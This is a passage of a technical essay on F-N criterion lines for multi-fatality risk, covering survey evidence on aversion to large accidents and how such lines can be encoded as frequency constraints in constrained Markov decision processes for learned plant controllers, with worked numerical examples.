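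The wording of a question can reverse the result. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people, one with a certain result and the other a gamble with the same average result. When the question described the results as lives saved, 72% chose the certain result. When it described them as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. When Druckman (2001) described both the deaths and the lives saved, 43% chose the certain result. An estimate of α from a single wording therefore depends partly on that wording.

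HSE also paid for research on whether people dread some kinds of death more than others. *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007) describes a study of 78 people in four British cities. Participants chose which of two causes of death should become more likely for them, by 10 or 30 in 50 million. They then said how large that increase would have to be before they switched to the other cause. They answered first without knowing the causes and again with the causes named, so the difference between the answers measured dread.

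People dreaded murder, train accidents, fires in public places and drowning, but had little or no dread of pedestrian accidents. The results for hazardous production plants were mixed. The researchers found that the low risk of dying in a train accident or a public fire offset the dread, so they recommended the same value per death for every cause in the study. They did not vary the number of people who died together, so the study gives no estimate of α, but it shows that dread of a kind of accident is separate from aversion to the number of people it kills.

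In the same report, Michael Spackman distinguishes people's views as users from their views as citizens. A passenger thinking about a journey may not care how many others would die in the same crash, but the same person might care when thinking about public policy. This makes studies of personal risk weaker evidence for a rule for society. The distinction explains less about the results for the Underground and for road accidents, because those questions were about preventing deaths among the public.

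### Fairness can favour concentrated deaths

Some people may choose the more catastrophic option because they think it is fairer. Rheinberger and Treich illustrate the problem with a coin toss that decides who dies in a group of two. In each situation in the table, the expected number of deaths is one.

| Situation | Heads | Tails | Equal chances beforehand | Equal outcomes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
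| A | Both live | Both die | Yes | Yes |
| B | Person 2 dies | Person 1 dies | Yes | No |
| C | Person 2 dies | Person 2 dies | No | No |

Someone averse to large accidents prefers B or C to A, because two people never die together in B or C. Someone who wants people to end up equally well off prefers A. The economist Thomas Schelling gave a similar example in 1968. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. Each person's chance of survival is the same however the family splits up, but flying together almost removes the chance that some will die and leave the others bereaved.

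Equal chances can also conflict with avoiding large accidents. Suppose that person i dies with probability pᵢ, independently of everyone else. The variance of the number of deaths is then

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = Σ pᵢ − Σ pᵢ².

If risks are independent and the expected number of deaths, Σ pᵢ, is fixed, sharing the risk equally minimizes Σ pᵢ² and therefore maximizes the variance of the number of deaths, Σ pᵢ − Σ pᵢ². This illustrates a conflict between sharing risk equally and avoiding large accidents, which the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in 1980 for independent risks. If deaths can have a common cause, risk can sometimes be shared more equally without making large accidents more likely.

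Keller and Sarin asked 53 participants how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. A low dose for everyone leaves each person with a 10% chance of dying. A higher dose for 50 of them reduces their chance to 5% but leaves the other 50 at 15%. Either way, the expected number of deaths is ten. All but one participant chose equal doses, and their answers about which option was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly.

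Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance, because equal doses give the wider spread of deaths. But the formula above gives variances of 9 and 8.75, or standard deviations of 3.00 and 2.96 deaths. The options are almost equally catastrophic but differ greatly in fairness, so the result is weak evidence about attitudes to large accidents. Some of the other studies in their list may have the same problem.

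The usual ways of adding up welfare are neutral between A and B, including the plain sum and two common versions that give priority to people who are worse off. To prefer B, a planner needs a rule in which the badness of one person's death depends on who else dies. Such a rule can favour an option that is worse for everyone. Suppose that in option D there is a 98% chance that exactly one person dies, each equally likely to be the one, and a 2% chance that both die. Each person's chance of death is 51%, compared with 50% in A. With α = 2, the expected badness of D is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 4 = 1.06, compared with 0.5 × 4 = 2 for A, so the planner chooses D.

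### Three meanings of aversion

"Aversion to large accidents" can mean the view that the deaths themselves are worse when they happen together. Most of the surveys above tested for this view, and most of their respondents rejected it.

"Worse" can also refer to indirect consequences. A large accident may destroy trust in an industry, close plants or leave a town without a hospital or an employer. The psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued in 1984 that such effects depend less on the number of deaths than on whether the accident makes future disasters seem more likely. A small accident in a system that people do not understand may therefore have enormous consequences, while an accident that kills many people in a familiar system may change little. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, for example, killed nobody at the time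 but led to years of new regulation and public opposition.

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) concluded that policy should not rely on any function of the number of deaths, whatever its exponent, and proposed modelling the events likely to follow an accident instead. By the same reasoning, one death caused by a learned controller that runs hundreds of plants could matter more than ten deaths at a plant with its own control system, because every copy of the controller may have the same fault. An F-N curve would rank the ten-death accident as worse.

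As part of their study, Slovic and colleagues also surveyed several hundred students. More than 70% preferred reducing the frequency of accidents with one death to reducing the frequency of accidents with 300 deaths, although reducing the large accidents would have lowered expected deaths by 10%. People can thus reject giving extra weight to deaths in large accidents even though some accidents have very large effects on their society.

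Evidence from British railways is consistent with the signal argument. In 1998, 20% of 130 people surveyed thought the possibility of large accidents was a good reason to give rail safety priority over road safety. Soon afterwards, a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people and received heavy press coverage. In a follow-up study of 150 people, the share was 23%. The value of preventing a rail death relative to a road death rose much more, from 0.83 to 1.00. The crash may have made people more worried about railways without changing their view of large accidents in general. However, the second group came from the London commuter area and had a quota of regular rail users, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the crash from the change in the sample.

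Finally, aversion can mean that politicians, regulators and companies fear the reaction to a large accident. British Rail's £2 million reflected blame falling on the rail industry, alongside dread, lack of control and the potential for catastrophe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the public overestimates the probability of dreaded events and that policymakers respond to those fears, so rich countries spend too much on preventing rare disasters. Rheinberger's participants, by contrast, said afterwards that officials should answer for repeated small accidents, and they saw rare large ones as chance events.

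These meanings call for different constraints on a policy. If deaths are worse when they happen together, a steeper criterion line expresses that. If the concern is lost trust or the closure of an industry, a designer can separately constrain the events that cause it, including those that kill nobody. If a regulator wants to avoid blame, it should say so, because using a steep line would present the regulator's interest as the public's.

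### What surveys imply for the exponent

The surveys give little support to the claim that a slope of −2 reflects what the public wants, at least for transport accidents with up to a few hundred deaths. They support a slope of −1 better, but they do not prove it right, because the questions were hypothetical, most people have never had to choose between risks to other people's lives, and the researchers usually told respondents to ignore the cost of their decisions.

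An estimated exponent below 1 is also a poor reason to make a criterion line flatter. Psychologists have found that people become less sensitive to each additional death as the total rises, an effect called psychophysical numbing. People may judge an accident with 1,000 deaths to be less than ten times as bad as one with 100 because 1,000 deaths are hard to imagine. A regulator could reasonably refuse to build that limitation into a safety rule.

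A survey also cannot settle a moral question, as an example from Sunstein shows. He compares a problem that has a 1 in a million chance of killing 200 million people with one that is certain to kill 200, so the expected number of deaths is the same. Sunstein thinks the first deserves priority because losing most of the population of the United States would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. His respondents leaned the other way. He argues that people often neglect low-probability disasters, so he would not give up his view because of their answers.

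Most of the studies involved fewer than 1,000 people at risk, but criterion lines extend to thousands of deaths. A straight line uses the same exponent throughout, so it cannot represent the view that deaths count equally up to the point where a country can no longer recover and count for much more beyond it. Hong Kong's line, with a slope of −1 and a cut-off at 1,000 deaths, comes closer.

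## What a single expected-fatality budget cannot express

A learned policy can meet a limit on expected fatalities and still cross the F-N criterion line from which the limit was derived. Such a limit seems the natural constraint if each death counts equally however many people die together, and a constrained Markov decision process needs only one cost function to express it. HSE took a similar position when it told inspectors to judge sites by potential loss of life. Except where a source is named, the derivations and figures below are elementary arithmetic, not published results.

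### Adding up the curve

Let f(n) be the yearly frequency of accidents that kill exactly n people. Expected fatalities are the sum of n·f(n) over all n, and the F-N curve gives the same total:

Σ n·f(n) = F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + …

An accident that kills three people counts towards F(1), F(2) and F(3) but no later term. Adding up all the terms of the curve therefore counts the accident's frequency three times, once for each death.

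Suppose a system's F-N curve follows the line 0.01/n exactly up to n = 1,000, and the system has no larger accidents. Its expected fatalities are 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) = 0.01 × 7.485, or about 0.075 a year. This is 75,000 per million years, which matches the boundary of HSE's worst band. HSE probably summed over whole numbers of deaths up to 1,000, because integrating from 1 to 1,000 gives only 69,000.

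HSE's lower boundary, 520, is not exactly a hundredth of the upper one, apparently because HSE used a shorter line for it. Summed the same way, the line 0.0001/n gives 749 expected deaths per million years if it runs to 1,000 deaths and 519 if it stops at 100.

A criterion line with slope −1 gives a finite number of expected deaths per year only if accident size is capped. If the line allows accidents with n or more deaths at a frequency of 0.01/n per year, the total is 0.052 deaths a year with a cap of 100 deaths, 0.075 with a cap of 1,000 and 0.098 with a cap of 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the cap adds about 0.023. A designer who uses this total as the budget therefore allows more expected deaths from a system whose worst possible accident is larger.

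### Three profiles with the same total

Three imaginary systems each cause 0.075 expected deaths a year.

| Profile | Accidents | F(1) per year | F(1,000) per year | Largest multiple of 0.01/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the line | Every size from 1 to 1,000 deaths, as often as the line allows | 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| One catastrophe | 1,000 deaths, once in about 13,300 years | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5, at 1,000 deaths |
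| Single deaths | 1 death, once in about 13 years | 0.075 | 0 | 7.5, at 1 death |

An expected-fatality budget of 0.075 admits all three systems, while the line admits only the system whose F-N curve lies on it. The line limits the total risk and also how often both small and large accidents can happen. It therefore rejects even the system with only single deaths, which anyone averse to large accidents would prefer to the other two.

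A slope of −1 is therefore "risk neutral" only in a narrow sense. If all of a system's accidents are of one size n and it just touches the line, its expected fatalities are n × 0.01/n = 0.01 a year, whatever n is. In *F-N Criterion lines*, Høj compares such a system with one that touches the line everywhere, which has 0.075 expected fatalities a year. Both just meet the criterion, but the second has 7.5 times the expected fatalities of the first, and Høj concludes that nobody should use such lines to evaluate risk.

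Maximizing reward can move a learned policy from one of these profiles to another. Suppose a controller can earn extra reward by skipping inspections, which causes single deaths, or by storing more gas, which risks an accident with 1,000 deaths. Skipping inspections earns 50 units of reward per expected death, and storing gas earns 51. If either shortcut alone could use up a budget of 0.075 expected deaths a year, the best policy puts all of it into storing gas. The 1,000-death accident then happens 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, and the extra reward is 3.83, compared with 3.75 from skipping inspections. A 2% advantage in reward puts all the risk into the largest accident, and reversing that advantage would put it all into single deaths. The optimum doesn't mix the two because the reward and the constraint are both weighted sums, so a mixture earns nothing extra.

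Under the line, the same controller could let the large accident happen 10⁻⁵ times a year and single deaths just under 0.01 times a year. It would cause about 0.02 expected deaths a year and earn about 1.01 units of extra reward. Protecting against catastrophe in this way reduces the controller's extra reward by nearly three quarters compared with the budget.

A small enough budget can guarantee that a policy stays below the line. Every accident counted in F(n) kills at least n people, so by Markov's inequality n·F(n) cannot exceed the expected fatalities. A budget of b therefore ensures that F(n) ≤ b/n, and a budget of 0.01 enforces the whole line 0.01/n. But the line allows a total 7.5 times larger for accidents of up to 1,000 deaths, and the smaller budget would halve the reward that the controller earns under the line. An expected total between 0.01 and 0.075 does not determine whether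 a system passes.

### The gap under the Dutch line

The mismatch is much larger for a steep line. The Dutch line, 0.001/n², starts at 10 deaths. Suppose a system's F-N curve follows it from 10 to 1,000 deaths, and the system has no smaller accidents. F(n) is then 10⁻⁵ for every n up to 10, which contributes 10⁻⁴ expected deaths a year. Values of n from 11 to 1,000 contribute another 0.94 × 10⁻⁴, for a total of 1.94 × 10⁻⁴.

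The F-N line with slope −2 allows 1.94 × 10⁻⁴ expected deaths a year in total. If accidents with 1,000 deaths use that whole allowance, they can happen 1.94 × 10⁻⁷ times a year, about 190 times the 10⁻⁹ that the line allows. If accidents with 10 deaths use it instead, they exceed the line by a factor of only 1.9. Accidents with 100 or more deaths make up only about a tenth of the expected deaths that this line allows, compared with 44% under the line 0.01/n. A budget on the total lets the policy move the other nine tenths into accidents that large.

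To enforce the Dutch line up to 1,000 deaths with only a budget on expected fatalities, a designer would have to set the budget at 10⁻⁶ deaths a year, about 1/190 of the expected fatalities from a system on the line.

### Giving large accidents more weight

A designer who wants to keep a single constraint can change what it adds up. A weighted risk integral replaces n by n^a:

Σ f(n)·n^a ≤ B.

A constraint can instead limit the expected value of n^a, where n is the number of deaths in an accident. With a = 1 this is the budget on expected fatalities, and with a above 1 it gives each death more weight in a large accident than in a small one. Using it in a constrained Markov decision process changes only the cost function, which becomes the expected value of n^a for each state and action. The program remains linear in the occupancy measure.

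HSE's specialists used integrals of this kind for decades. In *Numerical Risk Assessment and Land Use Planning*, Carter, Hirst and colleagues (2001) define the risk integral as the sum of N × F(N) over all N. An accident with m deaths therefore contributes 1 + 2 + … + m = m(m + 1)/2, so one accident with 100 deaths counts as much as 5,050 accidents with one death each. They call this "a substantial allowance for numerical risk aversion" and consider it appropriate.

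Their housing example is consistent with that weighting. Thirty houses on 1.2 hectares, at a risk of 1 in a million a year, have a scaled risk integral of about 2,500, which includes dividing the total by the development's area. If the houses have 75 residents and one accident would reach all of them, the formula gives 75 × 76/2 ÷ 1.2 = 2,375. The closeness of the two figures also supports reading HSE's integrals as numbers per million years.

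The risk integral in HSE's later circular gave large accidents less weight than the 2001 integral did. HSE put the upper boundary at about 500,000. An exponent of a = 1.4 fits that figure, since it gives the line 0.01/n up to 1,000 deaths a weighted total of about 0.52 a year, or 520,000 per million years. For the lower line, stopped at 100 deaths, the same exponent gives 1,860, and HSE's figure is 2,000. With this exponent, the circular's integral counts each death in a 1,000-death accident about 16 times as much as the death in a single-death accident. The 2001 integral counted it about 500 times as much, and potential loss of life counts both the same.

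The table shows what three weighted budgets allow. Each budget equals the weighted total of a system exactly on the criterion line 0.01/n up to 1,000 deaths. The last column describes a system that starts on the line, eliminates every accident with fewer than 100 deaths and uses the freed budget for more frequent 1,000-death accidents.

| Exponent a | Budget B per year | Single deaths only: multiple of the line | 1,000-death accident only: multiple of the line | After eliminating accidents below 100 deaths: multiple of the line at 1,000 |
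|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| 1.4 | 0.52 | 52 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 19.9 | 1,990 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

A larger exponent gives the large accident more weight, but a good record on small accidents can still offset part of it. The excess at 1,000 deaths shrinks as a rises but never quite disappears, and the limit on small accidents becomes almost meaningless. With a = 2, a system that eliminates a 1,000-death accident expected once in 100,000 years frees enough allowance for ten more single deaths every year, although that accident accounted for only 0.01 expected deaths a year.

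Weighting accidents by n^α, where α is the slope of the criterion line, makes the excess equal at both ends. Høj notes that this slope is equivalent to the exponent of a disutility function, which measures how bad an accident with n deaths is. For systems with one accident size the equivalence is exact, because n^α × L/n^α = L for every n. But for a system on the Dutch line from 10 to 1,000 deaths, the total weighted by n² is 0.010, ten times the 0.001 of a system with one accident size. A budget of 0.010 would allow either an accident with 10 deaths or one with 1,000 deaths ten times as often as the line does, which is far less than 190 times but still a large excess.

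Høj also objects to an exponent of 2 as a measure of harm. He values preventing one death at 7 million Swiss francs. With an exponent of 2, an accident with 100 deaths then carries an extra penalty of about 69 billion francs, and one with 1,000 deaths almost 7 trillion. For comparison, the world's yearly output is less than 100 trillion. An exponent of 1.4 reduces the extra penalty for 1,000 deaths to about 104 billion. Høj recommends estimating the indirect consequences of a large accident and including them directly, which a designer can do by choosing a u(n) that is not a power of n.

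### The mean plus k standard deviations

The Dutch flood defence committee's rule, E(N) + kσ(N) ≤ 100β, adds risk aversion in another way, by penalising the spread of the yearly death toll. TU Delft, which credits the reasoning to Vrijling and colleagues, illustrates it with two systems that each have 0.01 expected deaths a year. One causes a single death with probability 0.01 a year, and the other kills 100 people with probability 0.0001 a year.

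In the chapter's example all N people die together, so the variance is p(1 − p)N², and the standard deviations are 0.0995 for the first system and about 1.0 for the second. With k = 3, the first system scores 0.31 and the second 3.01, so the rule penalises the concentrated risk about ten times as much. The chapter misprints the variance as p(1 − p)N, which is correct when each person dies independently. It therefore reports the second standard deviation as 0.1000, which would make the two scores almost equal.

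The rule is closely related to a weighted risk integral. If accidents of each size happen independently and at random, the number of accidents of size n in a year has variance f(n), and the deaths they cause have variance n²·f(n). The total variance is therefore Σ f(n)·n². When the expected number of deaths is small enough to ignore, the rule becomes

Σ f(n)·n² ≤ (100β/k)²,

which is a budget with a = 2. For accidents of a single size, it gives the slope of −2 again.

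With the values that match the Dutch line (1,000 sites, β = 0.03 and k = 3), the committee's rule allows each site a variance in annual deaths of about 0.001. A site on the line at every size from 10 to 1,000 deaths has about ten times that variance. With 1,000 such sites, E(N) + 3σ(N) would be about 9.7, more than three times the national limit of 3. The rule reproduces the Dutch line only when each site has a single kind of accident, and it is stricter than the line for mixed sites.

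The rule also permits trades between small and large accidents. With k = 3, a system on the 0.01/n line that eliminates every accident with fewer than 100 deaths can have its 1,000-death accident 11% more often and keep the same score. That increase is small, but the rule would also let single-death accidents become far more frequent in return for a small reduction in large ones, as the a = 2 budget does. Including the mean also makes the rule harder to use in a solver, because the standard deviation is not linear in the occupancy measure.

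### Why trading may be reasonable

Many decision theorists would regard the trades as a strength. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that criterion lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent judgements, and recommend minimising expected disutility, the average harm from accidents. Their proof of inconsistency applies to merging or splitting systems, but their criticism that the judgements are unreasonable also applies to single systems, because whether a system meets the line depends only on one extreme point of its curve.

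A system whose only possible accident kills 1,000 people and happens 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ times a year exceeds the criterion line F(n) = 0.01/n by 10%, so it fails, although it causes only 0.011 expected deaths a year. A system that follows the line exactly up to 1,000 deaths, with no larger accidents, passes, although it causes 0.075 expected deaths a year, almost seven times as many. No budget on expected deaths can reject the first system and accept the second.

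The line can also block a change that saves lives. Suppose the operator of a system on the line 0.01/n could eliminate all accidents with fewer than 10 deaths, but doing so would raise the frequency of the 1,000-death accident from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year. The small accidents cause 0.019 expected deaths a year and the increase would add 0.005, so the change would save about 1.4 lives a century. Both the line and the weighted budget with a = 1.4 would rule out the change. Anyone who counts deaths equally, as most respondents in the surveys did, has reason to make it.

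Even so, a fixed budget on expected fatalities differs from the rule that Evans and Verlander recommend, which is to minimise disutility. In a system that also earns reward, their rule gives harm a constant weight against reward. Under a budget, that weight is the Lagrange multiplier, which can differ greatly between systems with the same budget. For the controller that ran fast at night, it was 50 units of reward per expected death. A controller with more valuable production would have a higher weight under the same budget, and one that never reached its budget would have a weight of zero.

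The disagreement is over whether any reduction in small accidents can compensate for a more frequent catastrophe. A disutility function always gives an exchange rate between the two, however steep, while a criterion line gives none. Some risk analysts think expected utility theory misses part of what matters here. Momal, in *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion*, builds on the work of Farmer, an early writer on nuclear safety, and proposes a form of risk aversion that goes beyond that theory. It is meant for cases such as nuclear power, where operators can make an accident less likely but not less severe. A panel of nuclear safety professionals tended to confirm Farmer's views, but this is evidence of one profession's attitudes and does not show that they are justified.

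A more practical reason to limit trades is that the frequency of small accidents is easier to check than the frequency of large ones. In the example above, a few centuries of combined operation at similar sites would show the operator whether the small accidents had stopped, but nobody could observe the large accidents becoming more frequent, from once in 100,000 years to once in 67,000. The change saves lives only if the true increase is less than about four times the modelled one, and a solver that searches for options that use little of the budget will tend to choose the large accidents whose frequency the model underestimates most.

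## Encoding the line as limits on accident frequency by size

A criterion line limits F(n) separately at every n, whereas a budget on expected fatalities limits only the sum of F(n) over all n. Both kinds of limit are linear in the occupancy measure, so a designer can give a solver the line as a list of ordinary expected-cost constraints. This encoding is derived from standard linear programming and is not a published method. The arithmetic is also unpublished, except where a source is cited.

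### A cost for each accident size

Choose a number of deaths n. In any step in which an accident kills n or more people, the system pays a cost cₙ of 1, and in every other step it pays 0. Given the state and action, the average of this cost is a probability:

pₙ(s, a) = probability that an accident with n or more deaths happens when the system takes action a in state s.

If a year has H steps (8,760 if each step is an hour), the occupancy measure μ(s, a) gives the yearly frequency of such accidents:

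F(n) = H · Σ μ(s, a) pₙ(s, a), over all pairs of state and action.

This is a weighted sum of the unknowns, like the average cost in any constrained Markov decision process. The limit F(n) ≤ L/n^α is an exceedance constraint, because it limits how often single accidents reach or exceed a given size. With K chosen sizes n₁ < n₂ < … < n_K, the whole problem is to maximise Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a) subject to:

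- H · Σ μ(s, a) pₙ(s, a) ≤ L/n^α, for each of the K chosen sizes n
- Σₐ μ(s′, a) = Σ μ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a), for every state s′
- Σ μ(s, a) = 1, and no share is negative

The second line requires the policy to be in each state as often as it arrives there. Only the K limits in the first line are new, and each adds one row to the linear program. Some optimal policy uses at most K actions beyond one per state, so with ten limits it chooses at random in at most ten states.

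The program needs no chance constraint, because the limits apply to single accidents and not to the total harm over a year. In a Markov model, the probability that an accident with n or more deaths starts in a given step depends only on the current state and action.

In any step, the 0-or-1 costs c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + … add up to the number of people who die, so their sum is the usual expected-fatality cost. The weighted risk integrals add up the same costs with larger weights for larger n. The F-N line instead limits each cost separately.

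An accident that lasts longer than one step should still count as one accident. A fire that kills 4 people in its first hour, 5 in its second and 6 in its third has 15 deaths in total. A model that treated each hour separately would record three accidents with 4 to 6 deaths, and a solver could then favour slow disasters over sudden ones. The state therefore has to include the number of deaths so far in the current accident, and the model applies cₙ in the step when that number first reaches n. The fire then counts once towards each of F(1) to F(15). However, a running count from 0 to 1,000 can multiply the number of states by about a thousand.

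### Which sizes to limit

If a model has only a few possible death counts, limits at those counts enforce the whole line. For the three-accident plant, for example, checks at 1, 10 and 200 deaths were enough.

If simulated accidents can kill any number of people, a designer may want to limit frequency at only some sizes, but accidents between those sizes can then exceed the line. Suppose the chosen sizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. An accident that kills 15 people counts towards F(8) but not F(16). Under the line 0.01/n, the limit at 8 deaths is 0.00125 a year, so 15-death accidents can happen that often, which is 1.9 times the 0.00067 a year that the line allows. With doubling sizes, the frequency can approach 2 times the line at slope −1 and 4 times at slope −2. In general, if each size is ρ times the one before, it can approach ρ^α times the line at slope −α.

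Every accident in the band from 8 to 15 deaths uses the same allowance, and a solver can exploit this. If deadlier accidents go with higher reward, for example because a larger store of gas is more profitable, the best policy has accidents at the top of the band. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) similarly criticizes the probability of failure, the standard measure in reliability engineering, because it does not reflect how catastrophic a failure is and depends on where the designer puts the threshold. A single exceedance constraint has both faults, and adding thresholds reduces them.

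A designer can also remove the excess by tightening each limit to the line's value at the largest size in its band, so that F(8) may not exceed 0.01/15. The policy then stays below the line at every n, but an accident with exactly 8 deaths may happen only about half as often as the line allows. Spacing the limits more closely reduces this loss. Keeping it to 10% between 1 and 1,000 deaths takes at most about 73 limits at slope −1 and about twice as many at slope −2.

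The largest size needs separate treatment. If the last limit is at 1,000 deaths, an accident that kills 100,000 uses no more of the allowance than one that kills 1,000, and no spacing rule helps. The regulators' cut-offs deal with this in different ways:

- The Australian line for dams is level from 100 deaths upwards, so a limit on F(100) covers everything above it exactly, and the designer needs no more thresholds.
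- Hong Kong's line stops at 1,000 deaths, which amounts to a limit of zero on anything larger. A policy can meet a limit of zero only by avoiding every action with any estimated probability of such an accident. If the model assigns 10⁻¹² to every available action, no policy complies.

For a vertical cut-off, the designer must then replace zero with some small positive frequency, which the Hong Kong guidelines do not supply.

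### The line as a benchmark distribution

Statisticians have a name for a limit of this form. Imagine a benchmark system whose F-N curve is the criterion line. Let N be the number of deaths in one step of the real system, and Y the number in one step of the benchmark. Both are almost always zero, and the zeros belong in the distribution. TU Delft likewise starts its F-N curve from a full set of probabilities that includes the probability of no deaths. The criterion is then

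P(N ≥ n) ≤ P(Y ≥ n), for every n ≥ 1.

Dai, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints*, define first-order stochastic dominance in terms of financial returns. One portfolio dominates another if, for every possible return, it is at least as likely to exceed that return. Larger death counts are worse, so a policy complies with the line exactly when the benchmark's distribution of deaths first-order dominates the policy's.

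This has a consequence for the argument over disutility functions u(n). With u(0) = 0, and with f(n) again as the frequency of accidents with exactly n deaths,

Σ f(n) u(n) = Σ F(n) [u(n) − u(n − 1)].

If u never decreases, every difference u(n) − u(n−1) is zero or positive, so lowering F(n) at any n cannot raise expected disutility. A policy on or below the line therefore meets the budget for every such u. For the line 0.01/n up to 1,000 deaths, it meets all three weighted budgets, which are 0.075, 0.52 and 19.9 for exponents of 1, 1.4 and 2. Conversely, a policy that meets the budget for every nondecreasing u must meet the line, because u can be a step from 0 to 1 at any size n, which makes expected disutility equal to F(n).

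People who disagree about the exponent can thus agree that a policy below the line is no worse than the benchmark, though they may still disagree about whether the benchmark is acceptable and about policies that cross the line. A policy that crosses it at one accident size may be better on most people's view of harm, as in the example of the life-saving change.

Dominance also leaves many pairs of systems unranked, since one may have fewer small accidents and the other fewer large ones. Bedford (2013), in *Decision Making for Group Risk Reduction*, distinguishes the criterion line, which defines where an F-N curve may lie, from the ranking of curves needed to choose between ways to reduce risk. A number of authors have used disutility for that ranking since the mid-1970s. Constrained optimisation does not need the ranking because it uses reward to choose among the policies that comply. Nothing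 in the program favours a policy far below the line over one that touches it, so the solver uses the whole allowance whenever doing so earns reward.

### Haskell and Jain's weaker order

The closest published precedent is William Haskell and Rahul Jain's *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*. They compare the policy with a benchmark distribution, as the encoding above does, but they use a weaker order. In their version for costs, z(s, a) is the cost that matters, Y is the benchmark, and the policy must satisfy

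long-run average of (z − η)₊ ≤ E[(Y − η)₊], for every level η in a range.

Here (x)₊ is the larger of x and 0, so (z − η)₊ is the part of the cost above η. Requiring the policy's expected cost above η to be no larger than the benchmark's, for every η, compares the two in the increasing convex order. This is equivalent to requiring that the policy do no worse than the benchmark under every increasing convex disutility function, where convex means that each further unit of harm adds at least as much badness as the last. First-order dominance requires the same for all nondecreasing functions, including ones in which later deaths count for less.

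The yearly average of deaths beyond the first η in each accident is F(η + 1) + F(η + 2) + …, which is the area under the F-N curve to the right of η. The order requires this area to be no larger than the area under the criterion line to the right of η, for every η. This is the expected-fatality budget when η = 0 and a budget on the tail alone when η is higher. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Expectations* that second-order dominance, the same idea for rewards, amounts to comparing CVaR at every risk level.

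The table shows what the order allows if the benchmark is the line 0.01/n up to 1,000 deaths and all of a system's accidents are the same size.

| Deaths in each accident | Highest frequency under the line | Highest frequency under the convex order | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.075 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.0072 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |

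Under the convex order, a system can use unused allowance for large accidents to have more frequent small ones, but not the reverse. This answers one complaint about the line, that it rejects a system with 0.075 single-death accidents a year and nothing worse. The order accepts that system and rejects one with the same expected deaths, all from 1,000-death accidents, as would someone averse to large accidents. But the order allows 100-death accidents almost five times as often as the regulator's line does, so a designer who enforces the order cannot claim to have enforced the line.

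The order also depends heavily on where the benchmark stops. Without a cap on accident size, the line 0.01/n has infinite expected deaths, so the constraint would permit everything. Haskell and Jain assume a benchmark with a bounded range, which supplies the cap. Raising the cap from 1,000 to 10,000 deaths lets 1,000-death accidents happen 4.9 times as often. First-order limits do not depend on the cap, so the limit at 1,000 deaths is 10⁻⁵ under either cap.

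In Haskell and Jain's model, z is a fixed number for each state and action. If a designer sets z to the expected deaths for that pair, the method compares the distribution of averages and misses the accident sizes. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000 deaths and a one-in-a-thousand chance of one death both give z = 0.001. In Haskell and Jain's portfolio example, the return depends on tomorrow's prices as well as today's action, so they enlarge the state to include both days. For accidents, the designer can similarly put the death count into the state, or can replace (z − η)₊ with its average over the possible outcomes of each pair, which keeps the program linear.

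Dominance limits are usually much harder to handle than they are in a Markov decision process. Dai and colleagues describe the standard approach for ordinary decision problems, in which first-order limits require binary variables and second-order limits allow a linear program. In both cases the number of extra variables grows with the square of the number of possible outcomes, so 1,000 accident sizes would mean about a million extra variables. Haskell and Jain explain that a Markov decision process is easier because the unknown is the distribution itself, in the form of the occupancy measure, and the limits are linear in it. The same reasoning covers first-order limits. Their general proof for other orders assumes functions that vary continuously with the level, and the step functions in first-order limits do not, but ordinary linear programming theory is enough when there are finitely many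 states, actions and thresholds.

### Three modes under one line

An invented plant can run in three modes.

| Mode | Reward | Accident | Frequency per year in this mode | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 death | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 12 | 1,000 deaths | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.06 |
| C | 4 | none | 0 | 0 |

The budget of 0.075 expected deaths a year, derived from the line 0.01/n, does not restrict the plant. Running mode B all the time stays within the budget, so the solver does that and earns 12. The 1,000-death accident then happens six times as often as the line allows.

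The line needs only two limits, because the model contains only two accident sizes. Let a, b and c be the shares of time in the three modes. Then

0.05a + 0.00006b ≤ 0.01, for accidents with 1 or more deaths
0.00006b ≤ 0.00001, for accidents with 1,000 deaths.

The second limit allows mode B for a sixth of the time. Accidents in mode B also count towards the first limit, but they use only 0.00001 of the 0.01. The remaining 0.00999 allows mode A for 0.00999/0.05, or just under 20% of the time. The plant spends the other 63% in mode C, and the average reward is 12/6 + 10 × 0.1998 + 4 × 0.6335 = 6.53.

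The next table compares this result with other constraints on the same plant. The convex order uses the line 0.01/n up to 1,000 deaths as its benchmark.

| Constraint | Time in A | Time in B | Time in C | Reward | 1,000-death accidents per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 0.075 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 12 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.060 |
| Convex order | 83% | 17% | 0% | 10.33 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.052 |
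| Line 0.01/n | 20% | 17% | 63% | 6.53 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.020 |
| Line 0.01/n² | 20% | 0.02% | 80% | 5.20 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.010 |

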